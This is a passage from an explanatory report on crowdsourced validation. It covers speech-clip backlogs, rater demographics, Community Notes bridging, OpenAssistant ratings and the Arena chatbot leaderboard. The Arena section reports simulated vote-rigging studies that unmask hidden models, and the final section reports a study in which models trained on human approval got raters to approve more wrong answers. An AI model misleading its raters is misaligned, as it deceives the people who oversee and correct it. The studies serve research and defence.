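Most of the waiting clips are probably usable, since listeners had approved 94% of the Pashto clips on which they reached a verdict. However, people who approve clip after clip tend to miss the rare bad one, so the true share of good clips may be lower.

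Clearing the March backlog would take about 8,600 hours, at 2.32 votes per clip and seven seconds per vote. A hundred people listening for an hour a day could finish in three months if nobody added more recordings.

### Why a queue keeps growing

Suppose people upload 1,000 clips a day and each needs 2.32 votes on average, for a total of 2,320 votes a day. If listeners cast only 1,500, they clear about 647 clips, and the backlog grows by 353 a day. After a year, about 129,000 clips are waiting. If listeners took the oldest clips first, a clip uploaded then would wait more than six months.

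The shortage gets worse if a few heavy contributors leave. In the iguana project, ten people cast 18% of the votes. If ten people cast the same share here and all of them quit, the remaining 1,230 votes a day would clear only 530 clips. The backlog would then grow by 470 clips a day, a third faster than before.

This kind of concentration is normal on Zooniverse. Pearson and colleagues found that 18% of logged-in volunteers made 80% of the logged-in classifications. In the tuberculosis drug project described in *A crowd of BashTheBug volunteers*, 1,115 of 9,372 volunteers classified a single image and never returned, while the top ten did 13% of the work. Heavy contributors get more practice, as *The LOFAR Two-Metre Sky Survey (LoTSS)* (2023) points out, but their habits and mistakes also affect more of the data.

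Interest usually fades after a project's launch. Volunteers made 129,338 classifications on the first day of a search for asteroids with comet-like tails, compared with an average of 12,770 a day, according to *The Active Asteroids Citizen Science Program* (2024). At 15 classifications per image, that is enough to finish about 8,600 images on the first day but only about 850 on an average one. A project that plans its workload around the launch will soon fall behind. Supernova Hunters, another Zooniverse project, avoids some of this decline by releasing new images every week, and many volunteers come back for them.

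A shortage of reviewers on Wikipedia can cause very long waits, as on the Russian edition. Tom Simonite reported in *MIT Technology Review* that the number of active editors on English Wikipedia fell from about 51,000 in 2007 to about 31,000 in 2013. Aaron Halfaker and colleagues argued in 2013 that strict checking was partly to blame. Editors and automated tools were rejecting more of newcomers' well-meant edits, and newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay, so checking that is too harsh can leave fewer future checkers.

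The number of disputes on Polymarket is also growing quickly. According to Chepkova, more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025. That is more than eight a day, over two and a half times the 2025 rate. UMA penalises token holders who skip a vote, so they are more likely to spend less time on each case than to leave some waiting. That makes it more tempting to follow the expected majority.

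### When machines contribute and validate

Machine-made contributions lengthen the queue even if validators reject every one. Suppose a program adds 1,000 synthetic clips a day to the 1,000 human ones, and listeners always reject a synthetic clip with two votes. If listeners choose clips at random, their 1,500 daily votes will clear 347 human clips instead of 647. The uploader needs almost no time to make each synthetic clip, but two people still have to listen to it. Wikipedia's rules on machine-written text address the same imbalance.

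Validators can also use language models to do their work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had used crowdsourcing to collect written answers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The share who received such answers is probably higher, since more experienced researchers noticed them more often. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated that 30–40% of crowd workers used models to produce text, and found that 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

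The rate of language model use depends heavily on where researchers recruit. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two sites and flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of 49 MTurk participants as using language models. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or even been the same person. The samples were small and the detection method can make mistakes, but neither could plausibly explain such a large gap.

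These studies mostly concern written answers, which can show signs of AI use, such as a generic style or strong similarities between workers. But a "yes" from a model looks the same as a "yes" from a person. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) collected people's judgments of online posts, and because the answers alone couldn't reveal AI use, the researchers watched for behaviour such as copying a post's text. They also prohibited AI use and blocked browser-based agents, but acknowledged that no precautions could guarantee compliance.

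Individual judgments might improve if workers used a model. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers agreed less with the other human annotators than language models did. But workers who consult the same model no longer judge independently. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. If three validators all copy its answers, their majority is also right 90% of the time, about the same as the majority of three independent people who are each right 80% of the time. Copying would hurt a panel of fifteen much more, because the majority of fifteen such independent people would be right 99.6% of the time.

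### Which remedies help

Shorter sessions are the obvious remedy for tired validators, and the laboratory evidence supports short breaks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gave each crowd worker only 20 texts per task to limit fatigue. But volunteers may not come back after a break, so a project with a long queue should suggest a pause or a change of task before it imposes a session limit.

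Test items can keep validators alert as well as measure their performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for rare letters, mixing in test items that always contained a target and giving feedback on them. In one experiment, people found 75.6% of the real targets with the test items and 68.0% without. But when the test items contained only one of two possible targets, people got no better at finding the other. Test clips with misread words might therefore not help listeners notice synthetic voices.

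Test items also use up votes. Becker and colleagues added 50 test items to every 150 real displays. If a project instead used those 50 votes to give a third of the displays a second look, and people's misses were independent, it would find about 75.3% of the targets, almost the same improvement as with test items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not lead to more cancers being detected than having a second reader. A second look can also catch kinds of error that nobody thought to include in the test items, though it won't help if both people miss the same things.

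Unlike those two remedies, early stopping shortens the queue, especially in projects that collect many labels per item, such as Galaxy Zoo. Common Voice would save less because two votes per clip is already few, but it could accept or reject some clips after a single vote. In the example with 1,500 votes a day, listeners could then judge all 1,000 new clips and have 500 votes left. They would accept 704 good clips a day instead of about 510, though the share of bad clips among accepted clips would rise from 1.6% to 3.3%. That may be worthwhile for training data, since cleaner clips brought no gain in the French experiment. The project could use the spare votes to check clips for the test set more carefully.

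A priority queue can make the waiting less harmful, although it can't clear more clips. Jahani and colleagues measured how unequally Pashto speakers had contributed to the validated clips and found a value of 0.941, on a scale from 0 (everyone contributes equally) to nearly 1 (one person contributes almost everything). Another clip from someone who already has thousands adds little variety, so listeners could check new speakers first. If the shortage continues, though, clips at the back of the queue may never get a verdict. Common Voice could also encourage people who record to spend more time listening. If recording a clip took as long as casting a vote, the people in the example could stop the backlog growing by recording 753 clips and casting 1,747 votes a day. They would record fewer clips than before but clear more.

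Pay can attract more validators and may help them detect rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. But pay also attracts people who want to finish as fast as they can. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 paid annotators, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. At $10 an hour, validating the Pashto backlog would cost about $86,000, or about $195,000 if the project had to discard the same share of the work.

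## Skewed demographics and agreement across groups

Attentive, honest validators can still produce skewed results if most of them come from one group and that group judges differently from everyone else. Unrepresentative contributors are a separate problem. A speech dataset can consist mostly of men's voices even if its validators are demographically balanced, and a dataset with varied accents can lose good clips because few of its validators know those accents. Platforms publish a fair amount about their contributors but very little about their validators.

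### Who contributes

In the English Common Voice release of March 2026, men recorded 43.3% of the clips and women 17.8%, according to Mozilla Common Voice. Nearly all the rest came from people who hadn't stated a gender.

| Stated gender | Share of clips | Share of speakers | Clips per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 43.3% | 18.6% | 60 |
| Women | 17.8% | 5.5% | 83 |
| Not stated | 38.9% | 78.1% | 13 |

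The speaker shares add up to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because some people changed their profiles. Heavy contributors are much more likely to fill in a profile, so the figures poorly represent the many people who record a few clips and leave. A large number of clips can also come from a small number of people, as with Scottish English, where 267 people recorded all 68,091 clips.

In the Pashto release of December 2025, Jahani and colleagues found that people in their twenties and thirties had recorded about 79% of the clips and people over sixty less than 0.1%. The inequality score mentioned earlier, a Gini coefficient of 0.941, is what would result if about 390 of the 6,654 speakers had recorded all the validated clips in equal amounts and the others none. These counts are approximate because one speaker sometimes has several IDs and several speakers sometimes share one, as Lin, Šterns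 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identity Disambiguation in Common Voice*. Speakers are also hard to group by accent because they describe their accents in their own words.

About 80% of Wikipedia's active editors were men in the Wikimedia Foundation's 2024 survey. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 14% of editors worldwide were women and 5% identified as gender-diverse. Among American editors, 16–18% were women. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights 2026*, the foundation runs the survey every two years and sent out the next one on 16 April 2026.

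Zooniverse's site-wide figures are much older. Zooniverse (2015) reported a 60/40 gender split and little skew by age, apart from a slight shortage of older people. Its volunteers also tend to be much better educated than the American public. The site has grown a lot since then, and the mix of volunteers varies between projects, so a team that needs to know who labelled its images should ask its own volunteers.

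Traders are harder to describe because exchanges record accounts, not people's backgrounds. Pew Research Center (2026) studied six weeks of trading using Polymarket's public activity data, which leave out its newer American platform. Kalshi doesn't release such data, so information about traders' backgrounds has to come from surveys. Huang and Dahlke (2026), in *Who Reports Using Polymarket?*, report that 17.7% of men and 14.2% of women in a sample of 1,000 American adults said they used Polymarket. About 23% of people under 50 said they did, compared with 7% of older people.

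Those percentages are probably too high. Overall, 15.7% of respondents said they used Polymarket, but AIBM (2026), an institute that studies boys and men, found that 14% of the public had used any betting, gambling or prediction platform in the previous six months. Some of Huang and Dahlke's respondents may have clicked without reading. Only 49% of the self-described users answered a basic civics question correctly, compared with 82.5% of other respondents. Careless answers would also make men and women look more alike than they are. In SSRS's *How many Americans use prediction markets for sports*, 5% of adults and 11% of men aged 18 to 34 said they traded on sports. None of these surveys shows whose money moves the price, which depends on the size of people's bets.

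### Who checks

Each row of a Common Voice release gives a clip's up-votes and down-votes and, if the speaker agreed to share them, the speaker's age, gender and accent. It gives no information about the listeners who voted, so a researcher can see that two people rejected a clip by an Indian speaker, but not whether either of them was Indian.

Surveys of Zooniverse volunteers and Wikipedia editors cover both contributors and validators, but Wikipedia's administrators have more power over disputes. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026) surveyed administrators of six language editions, and 805 of the 1,285 replied. The researchers asked about gender, age and education. They couldn't correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents because they had no reliable figures for administrators as a whole.

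The way editors choose administrators could preserve an existing skew. More than half of those surveyed said the unofficial requirements had been somewhat or very difficult to meet, while 69% said the official ones had not been very difficult. On the English and Indonesian editions, interviewees said candidates were informally expected to have a current administrator sponsor them. People often sponsor those who resemble them, although the study didn't test whether administrators do.

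### Do listeners reject accents?

In the 2023 Mozilla forum thread *Bias against accented speech from voting instead of transcribing*, Salsman argued that Common Voice's voting system discriminates against speakers with accents. Volunteers aren't trained in phonology, so they can't reliably tell an unfamiliar pronunciation from a misread word, even when they try to follow the guidelines. A down-vote also applies to the whole clip, so developers can't see which word caused the problem. Salsman wanted listeners to type what they heard instead of voting. If their text matched the sentence, they had understood the speaker, whatever they thought of the accent.

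Mozilla staff replied that votes are meant to check the recording quality and the words. They said that rejecting a clip because of its accent is a mistake, and that having several people review each clip keeps such mistakes to a minimum. The project also releases the rejected clips, so the data isn't lost. Staff added that transcription would exclude listeners who can read a language but don't write it in a standard form. They planned to try transcription for recordings of spontaneous speech, and asked Salsman for quantitative evidence of bias in the existing collections.

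Repeated review does little to prevent wrongful rejections when the listeners are all unfamiliar with an accent. Suppose each listener wrongly rejects 20% of good clips in a familiar accent and 40% in an unfamiliar one. If votes are independent, the two-vote rule rejects 10.4% of good clips in the familiar accent and 35.2% in the unfamiliar one. Both error rates fall, but good clips in the unfamiliar accent go from being rejected twice as often as the others to more than three times as often.

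The closest thing to a test is *Artie Bias Corpus* (2020), published three years before the thread. Meyer, Rauchenstein and colleagues themselves rechecked 1,903 English clips that volunteers had approved, and kept those that two of three reviewers accepted. They also left out children's voices and two other clips. All the reviewers were native speakers of American English.

| Speaker's stated accent | Approved clips | Share removed |
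|---|---|---|
| United States | 616 | 9.4% |
| India and South Asia | 281 | 6.0% |
| England | 151 | 13.2% |
| Canada | 55 | 23.6% |
| "Other" | 33 | 27.3% |

Meyer and colleagues found no strong evidence that they had been biased against any group. The high removal rate for "other" could reflect bias against non-native accents, because they thought many speakers with such accents had chosen that label, but it comes from only nine removed clips. Canadian clips also had a high removal rate, although American reviewers presumably find Canadian speech easy to follow.

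More importantly, the experiment started with clips that volunteers had accepted, so it could not measure the error in dispute, which is rejecting good clips for their accent. The low removal rate for Indian speakers could even result from bias. If volunteers had been too strict with these speakers, only their clearest recordings would have reached the reviewers.

A Mozilla participant in the thread suggested a better test, in which researchers draw a random sample of rejected clips and count how many were rejected because of accent. They would need reviewers who know the accents, and they should also check accepted clips to compare error rates for each group. Salsman's explanation is plausible, but nobody will know how large the effect is until someone runs this test.

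This could seriously affect speech recognition, which already works less well for some accents. Meyer and colleagues found that a recogniser trained mostly on American English got 21.5% of characters wrong for American speakers and 40.5% for Indian speakers. Further training on Common Voice reduced these error rates to 20.0% and 34.5%, so clips in less familiar accents are among the most useful a project can keep.

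### Error or disagreement

Suppose 80% of validators belong to a group that accepts a certain item 90% of the time, and the other 20% belong to a group that accepts it 40% of the time. The pooled acceptance rate is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

If the two groups count equally, approval is (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65. A project that requires 70% approval would reject the item under this rule and accept it under the other, even though the votes are the same.

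Which figure is better depends on the question. If a recording has a misread word that only speakers of the dialect notice, the larger group is wrong. Equal weighting improves the result, but relying on the people who know the dialect would improve it more. If the smaller group rejects a good clip because its members don't know the accent, equal weighting makes the result worse.

Now suppose validators are judging whether a chatbot's joke about religion is acceptable. This question may have no correct answer. The 80% estimates how often a randomly chosen validator would accept the joke, and the 65% is the average of the two groups' rates. Neither figure shows that most people in the smaller group object to the joke, so a project should keep each group's rate separately.

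Asking people again helps to distinguish error from disagreement. If many change their answers when they see the same item a week later, carelessness or indecision probably explains part of the split between groups. If one group changes its mind after seeing a dictionary entry or a cited report, it had probably made a mistake. A split that remains after both tests is more likely to reflect different values or experiences. However, people can cling to factual errors, so a lasting split doesn't prove that a question has no right answer.

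### What raters' backgrounds change

Lora Aroyo and colleagues released the DICES dataset in 2023 to preserve this kind of disagreement about chatbot safety. In one part, 123 American raters of varied gender, age and ethnicity each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. In another, raters in the United States and India gave each of 990 conversations about 60 to 70 ratings. A typical labelling project uses three or five raters, which is too few to show whether raters split along demographic lines. If 49 of 123 raters consider an answer unsafe, a majority label of "safe" discards their views.

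For the PRISM dataset, published in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Each opening message received up to four answers, which the participant scored from 1 to 100, and the conversation continued with the highest-scoring model. The dataset links the scores to detailed profiles of the participants. Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the models depended partly on which participants they sampled.

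Later studies confirm that raters' backgrounds affect their ratings, but not always in the same way. In 2025, Dalia Ali and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 28% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers also trained models on the ratings and compared their toxicity using a single shared measure. Training that preserved the disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes, which discards minority views.

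Nora Petrova, Andrew Gordon and Enzo Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models by talking with them. Their preferences differed more by age than by any other demographic trait. A company whose raters are mostly in their twenties could therefore choose a model that older users like less, even if it balanced its raters by gender.

Raters can't express an unusual preference when the answers they have to choose between are nearly identical. Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries in 2025 and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. More diverse raters won't help unless they also get more diverse answers to compare.

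Demographics are still a poor guide to any one person's judgment. In 2025, Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models to predict individuals' ratings in five labelling tasks. The models improved mostly by learning the habits of particular raters, and learned little from traits such as age and gender. Men's and women's ratings can differ on average and still overlap a great deal, so it would be a mistake to treat one woman's vote as "the women's view".

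### Quotas and reweighting

A quota fixes the make-up of the panel in advance, while reweighting lets anyone vote and adjusts the totals afterwards. In the earlier example with 100 validators, a project could give each vote from the larger group a weight of 0.625 and each vote from the smaller group a weight of 2.5, so that each group has a total weight of 50.

The adjustment makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on a few people. Survey researchers estimate the loss with the formula

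effective votes = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Here the 100 votes are worth 10,000 / 156.25 = 64 equally weighted votes. If the smaller group had supplied only two votes, the 100 would be worth about 8, and one careless person could move the result by 25 percentage points. Reweighting also can't recover views that nobody expressed. If panels of three validators were drawn at random from the 80/20 pool, 51% would contain nobody from the smaller group. A project with small panels, such as Common Voice, would therefore need quotas or many more votes.

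Quotas avoid this but make the shortage of validators worse. To fill half of every panel, members of the smaller group would have to vote four times as often as everyone else, which could tire them. The number of quotas also grows quickly when a project combines traits. With two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups, it has 30 combinations to fill.

Balanced proportions may matter less than having many different people. In their French experiment, Maison and Estève also tried a training set balanced by age, gender and accent. It gave a word error rate of 16.9% for accented speech, compared with 17.4% for randomly chosen clips, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Using more speakers reduced errors for every group. But the balanced set had only about a fifth as many speakers as the random ones, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of balance from the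 effect of the number of speakers. It also tested only the choice of people who record clips, and the result might differ for people who judge them.

Quotas and weights both require someone to decide which groups count and how much. Equal weighting makes sense if a decision should be acceptable to every group. If the aim is to estimate how many users will like an answer, each group should count in proportion to its share of users. Both methods also require the project to collect personal information, which many volunteers prefer not to give.

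### Bridging on Community Notes

Bridging finds groups without asking people who they are. Its best-known use is Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that lets volunteers add notes to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In a study of the early pilot, Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that people tended to rate notes from political opponents as less helpful. Under a simple majority rule, the side with more raters would often decide which notes were rated helpful overall.

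Community Notes instead fits this model to the ratings:

rating ≈ baseline + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The baseline is the general level of ratings, and the rater term is higher for people who rate every note generously. Each viewpoint is a number that the algorithm infers from who agrees with whom. If a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product is positive and predicts a higher rating. The note term is the approval that the other terms don't explain. In the published version of the rule, X shows a note to everyone only if it has at least five ratings and a note term above 0.40.

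Suppose the baseline is 0.30, the rater terms are zero, and the viewpoints of the two groups in the earlier example are +1 and −1. If their average ratings are 0.9 and 0.4, then

0.30 + note term + note's viewpoint = 0.9
0.30 + note term − note's viewpoint = 0.4.

The note term is therefore 0.35 and the note's viewpoint 0.25. Other notes can be solved in the same way:

| Average rating by the 80% | Average rating by the 20% | Pooled rating | Note term | Shown? |
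|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.35 | No |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Yes |

X would show only the note with the lowest pooled rating. In this simple case, the baseline plus the note term equals the equally weighted average, so group size makes no difference.

The real algorithm also penalises large terms, and it penalises the note term five times as heavily as the viewpoints. This matters when only one side has rated a note. Suppose only people with a viewpoint of +1 have voted, and their average is 0.9. To fit that average exactly, the note term and the note's viewpoint must add up to 0.6, but the ratings don't determine how to divide it. The penalty is smallest with a note term of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.5. The model therefore attributes the approval mostly to partisanship until people on the other side approve too.

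The notes that pass seem to be accurate. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, 97.5% of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that, once X attached a note, a post received about 46% fewer reposts than it would have otherwise. Over the post's whole life the reduction was less than 12%, because most sharing happened before the note appeared. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found in 2024 that introducing Community Notes didn't significantly reduce overall engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that the notes came too late.

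Waiting for agreement causes some of the delay. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that notes took an average of 14 days to appear that year, down from more than 100 in 2022. More than 90% of the 1.76 million notes in its analysis never appeared. Many of those were presumably poor or unnecessary, but not all. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading election posts with accurate proposed notes in 2024 and found that X hadn't shown the notes on 209 of them. X also accepts notes written by AI, which gives people more notes to rate.

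The most divisive posts are the hardest to correct. A 2025 study of Community Notes in 13 countries by Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti found that the algorithm identified each country's main political divide well but, by design, failed to moderate the most polarising content. If one side rejects an accurate note, the system treats the split as a difference of viewpoint and withholds the note. In 2025 simulations by Bao Tran Truong and colleagues, a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could exploit this to suppress helpful notes they targeted. Bridging also doesn't protect against errors that both sides share.

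Withholding a doubtful note is often reasonable on a social network, where a false correction can do harm, but the same rule would work poorly for accented clips on Common Voice. Suppose listeners who know an accent accept 90% of the good clips in that accent, and other listeners accept 40%. If each clip needed approval from one listener in each group, and they judged independently, only 36% of the good clips would pass.

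## Checking human feedback used to train models

Suppose a rater compares two chatbot answers about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One says a few days. The other says two weeks and explains, fluently but wrongly, that the cold stops all bacteria from growing. The rater knows little about food and picks the second answer. The developer trains a reward model on this choice and many thousands of others, and the model then scores similar answers slightly higher.

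Other contributors could catch the mistake at several points:

| What peers could check | What they can ask | What they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Is the request clear and free of spam? | Most prompts come from one kind of user |
| The answer | Does a source support it? | A false claim that sounds right |
| The comparison | Would someone else pick the same side? | An error that both raters make |
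| The rater | Does this person judge the same item the same way twice? | A person who is consistently wrong |

### OpenAssistant

The closest precedent is OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that set out in 2023 to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's first dataset, which has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. More than 13,500 volunteers took part, and about 5% of the messages came from models.

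Volunteers played both sides of each conversation. One wrote an opening prompt, others replied as the assistant, and others continued from those replies, so a single prompt could grow into a tree of messages. Under the settings in the paper, three people reviewed each message, which needed a score of at least 0.6. If that score was the share of reviewers who approved, two out of three were enough, as on Common Voice.

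Reviewers had to do more under these guidelines than they do for Common Voice. They had to look up whether a reply was accurate and skip it if they couldn't tell. When ranking replies, they had to place an admission of ignorance below a correct answer but above an incorrect one. However, the released data include only scores and the number of reviewers, so nobody can tell a researched rating from a quick guess.

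Three volunteers ranked the replies to a message, and software merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. Suppose two people rank the replies A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C. All three put A and B above C, and two of the three put A above B. The software accepts these results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. The final order is A, B, C.

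The reward model then learns from three comparisons: A over B, A over C and B over C. These don't record that one volunteer preferred B to A, so the narrow result counts as much as the unanimous ones. Combined rankings can also form a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three people and three replies, every result in a loop is two to one, so the order depends on how the software breaks ties. Random rankings would produce a loop about 6% of the time.

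Contributors earned extra points when others ranked their replies highly and could lose points for spam. Moderators had a "Trollboard" listing the users with the most complaints and negative labels. The organisers banned people who pasted in ChatGPT's answers and searched for telltale phrases, but they acknowledged that some of those answers had probably got through.

The contributors were far from representative of the public. Of the 270 who answered a survey on the project's chat server, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. A few people supplied a large share of the data.

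Further training with a reward model based on the rankings raised one OpenAssistant model's score from 979 to 1,068 on a test in which a language model compares answers, but lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that the results were mixed partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, whereas the reward model had to score replies written by a language model. Peer review can't correct this, because the mismatch can exist even when every ranking is right.

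Yannic Kilcher, the founder, announced the project's closure in October 2023. According to Willison's *open assistant*, the organisers considered the project a success because other teams had trained on its data, but they could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. Although peer validation had reduced the need for staff, the project still needed some.

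OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* contains all data up to 5 November 2023. Reviewers rejected or moderators deleted 19,296 of its 208,584 messages, or about 9%, often because of a wrong language label. Only 13,854 of the 70,642 conversations were complete, and 63% were single prompts waiting to be chosen by lottery for someone to continue. Writing prompts was popular, but answering them took far more work. Common Voice has the same kind of backlog when people record clips faster than others listen to them.

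### How much disagreement is error

The best-known figures on agreement between raters date from 2022. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the company's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time. The two studies used different tasks, and in both, people compared answers from models much weaker than today's.

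An agreement rate alone doesn't show how many of the judgments are mistakes. Suppose raters give the same verdict on a repeated comparison 85% of the time. Two raters with identical preferences and this level of inconsistency would also agree 85% of the time. If the observed agreement is 73%, inconsistency explains 15 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement. The other 12 would arise if the raters had different preferences on about 17% of items.

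Inconsistency could account for an even larger share of the disagreement. In the small three-day experiment mentioned at the start, people repeated their earlier choice only 68% of the time. That much inconsistency could explain nearly all the disagreement in the older datasets, but the 68% figure comes from 75 repeats and could easily be off by ten percentage points.

Larger datasets also contain many inconsistent ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored in PRISM. In 20% of 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same exchange of greetings three times, as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers also found three pairs of differently worded prompts with the same meaning in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. People's ratings of the two versions differed by more than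 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

These inconsistencies don't simply cancel out. More consistent people rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't establish which verdicts were right. The researchers couldn't predict from people's backgrounds who would be inconsistent, so a project would have to repeat some items to find out.

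Repeated items can't detect when raters interpret a question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can answer consistently and still disagree with the other. The remedy is to word the question more clearly. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that when raters understand the question and still disagree, the way a project pools their judgments determines which interpretations the model can learn from.

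Some recent projects require agreement before they accept a label. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes six experts who graded role-play answers, with a label accepted only if at least two agreed. How strict this is depends on how many experts graded each answer. If there were three grades, such as good, normal and bad, two people grading at random would match a third of the time, and at least two of three people would match 78% of the time. With four or more people, at least two would always match. For judgments that change over time, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

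### Voting on a public leaderboard

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects comparisons from the public on a much larger scale. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use, rescaled so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. Companies advertise their models' rankings, so they have a reason to seek higher rankings than their models deserve.

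The top models are rated so closely that a small bias can move one several places. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the leading model beat the twentieth-ranked model only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points.

Dishonest voting is one possible source of bias. The site hides the models' names, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that the researchers could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated biased voting on a copy of the leaderboard. Six of the eight one-place moves among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 votes, and the hardest took 3,125. Models at the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) replayed about 1.7 million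 past votes and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank.

Both studies were simulations, and the site's operators said in early 2025 that they knew of no real attempts. They already used bot detection and limits on each user's activity, and they were adding logins and more bot tests. Limits help because a given model appears in few comparisons, so an attacker needs many conversations to get enough chances to vote on it. In one simulation, moving the second-placed model to the top took 696 votes, but casting them required about 45,000 conversations.

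The researchers also tested a detector that flags people whose votes differ from the usual pattern. It caught crude attackers but missed those who otherwise voted in line with the public ranking. Publishing a slightly scrambled ranking exposed these attackers but made the leaderboard less accurate. At the threshold used in the tests, the detector would flag about one honest user in 100. It would presumably flag people with unusual tastes more often, a serious drawback if the purpose is to learn what different people prefer.

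A company can also gain an advantage even when every voter is honest. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best result benefits from luck as well as quality. The researchers demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, adds that the version of Llama 4 that did well on the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta released.

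LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were within the expected margin of error and that any company could test several variants. It also rejected a simulation in which private testing added as much as 100 points, saying the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

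A rough calculation supports the operators' view of the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 13 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 50 about 14. Larger gains need real differences between the variants. But 13 points is enough to change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues are right that readers couldn't see how many variants had failed.

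New votes correct this error because a model's luck in testing does not carry over to them. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says that a model tested before release keeps a "preliminary" mark until it receives enough votes after its release. The site also publishes its ranking code and a list of retired models. Companies may still test several variants in private.

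Hays and colleagues propose a further defence, in which each company ranks its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that order, every model involved gets the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company submits two copies of a model and ranks copy A first, but the votes give A 1,052 points and B 1,069. Both receive 1,052, so the company gains nothing from the extra copy. The researchers prove that any remaining advantage shrinks as votes accumulate.

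These defences don't change what the voters are judging. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their models' training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that the test used a language model as the judge instead of human voters. The result may therefore not carry over to the real leaderboard, but it is still consistent with models learning what a particular audience likes.

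### Wrong answers that persuade

Raters' approval is a poor guide to an answer's accuracy if they can't spot the mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes this problem worse. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, then asked people to judge the results. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. The researchers knew the correct answers and paid more for correct judgments.

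| Task | Training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
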